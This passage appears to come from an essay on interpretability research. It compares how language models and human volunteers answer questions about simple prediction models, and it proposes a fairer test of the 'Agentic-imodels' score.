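Those gains are not comparable, because the language models could decline to answer, which Hong and Roth counted as a mistake, while the volunteers had to guess. In one typical condition, explanations raised the share of questions that the stronger model answered from 77% to 92%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%. In both cases the explanations mainly seem to have made the reader more willing to commit to an answer. The language models and the volunteers gave the same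 answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had guessed at random.

A convincing test of the Agentic-imodels score would give people and language models the same printouts, questions and rules about guessing. It would need perhaps 20 models with widely different scores, including some with long tables that a machine can read much faster than a person. The right answers would have to come from the program that makes the predictions. If the models that language models read best were also the ones people ran most accurately, the score could at least help researchers choose which models to test with people.

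Even then, the score would measure only the ability to answer questions about a model. In the apartment experiments, people who could run the formula were no better at noticing when it was wrong. A second part of the test could therefore include some models with a deliberate fault, such as a weight with the wrong sign, and compare how often people and language models find it.
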